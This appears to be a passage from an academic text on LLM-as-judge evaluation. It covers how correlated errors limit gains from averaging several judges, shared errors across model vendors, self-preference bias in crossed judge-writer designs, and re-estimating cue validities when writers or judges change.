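Using judges from other families removes the preference for their own family, but not the errors that most models share. For k judges who each have an achievement of r and correlate with one another at ρ, the formula for averaging two judges becomes

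r √(k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ))

If r is .5 and the judges share no errors, ρ is .25 and nine judges combined reach a correlation of .87. If shared errors raise ρ to .6, nine judges reach only .62, and adding more judges could not raise the correlation above .65.

Models from different vendors can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human raters' labels, and repeated nearly all of one judge's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since the raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the machines.

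A crossed design shows which judges favour which writers, but it misses a preference that all the judges share. If all four model families in Awuni and colleagues' study favoured Qwen's style for reasons unrelated to quality, the preference would raise Qwen's b and count as quality. The design therefore needs people among both the judges and the writers. Comparing the two groups of judges would then show whether machines prefer machine text to human text more strongly than people do. Deciding which group was right would require an independent criterion.

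Researchers need to re-estimate cue validities whenever the writers change. If the judge has changed too, they can have each judge assess both the old and the new texts. If both judges do worse on the new texts, the cues have probably become less valid or changed direction. If only the new judge does worse, and it does so on both sets of texts, the problem is how it uses the cues.
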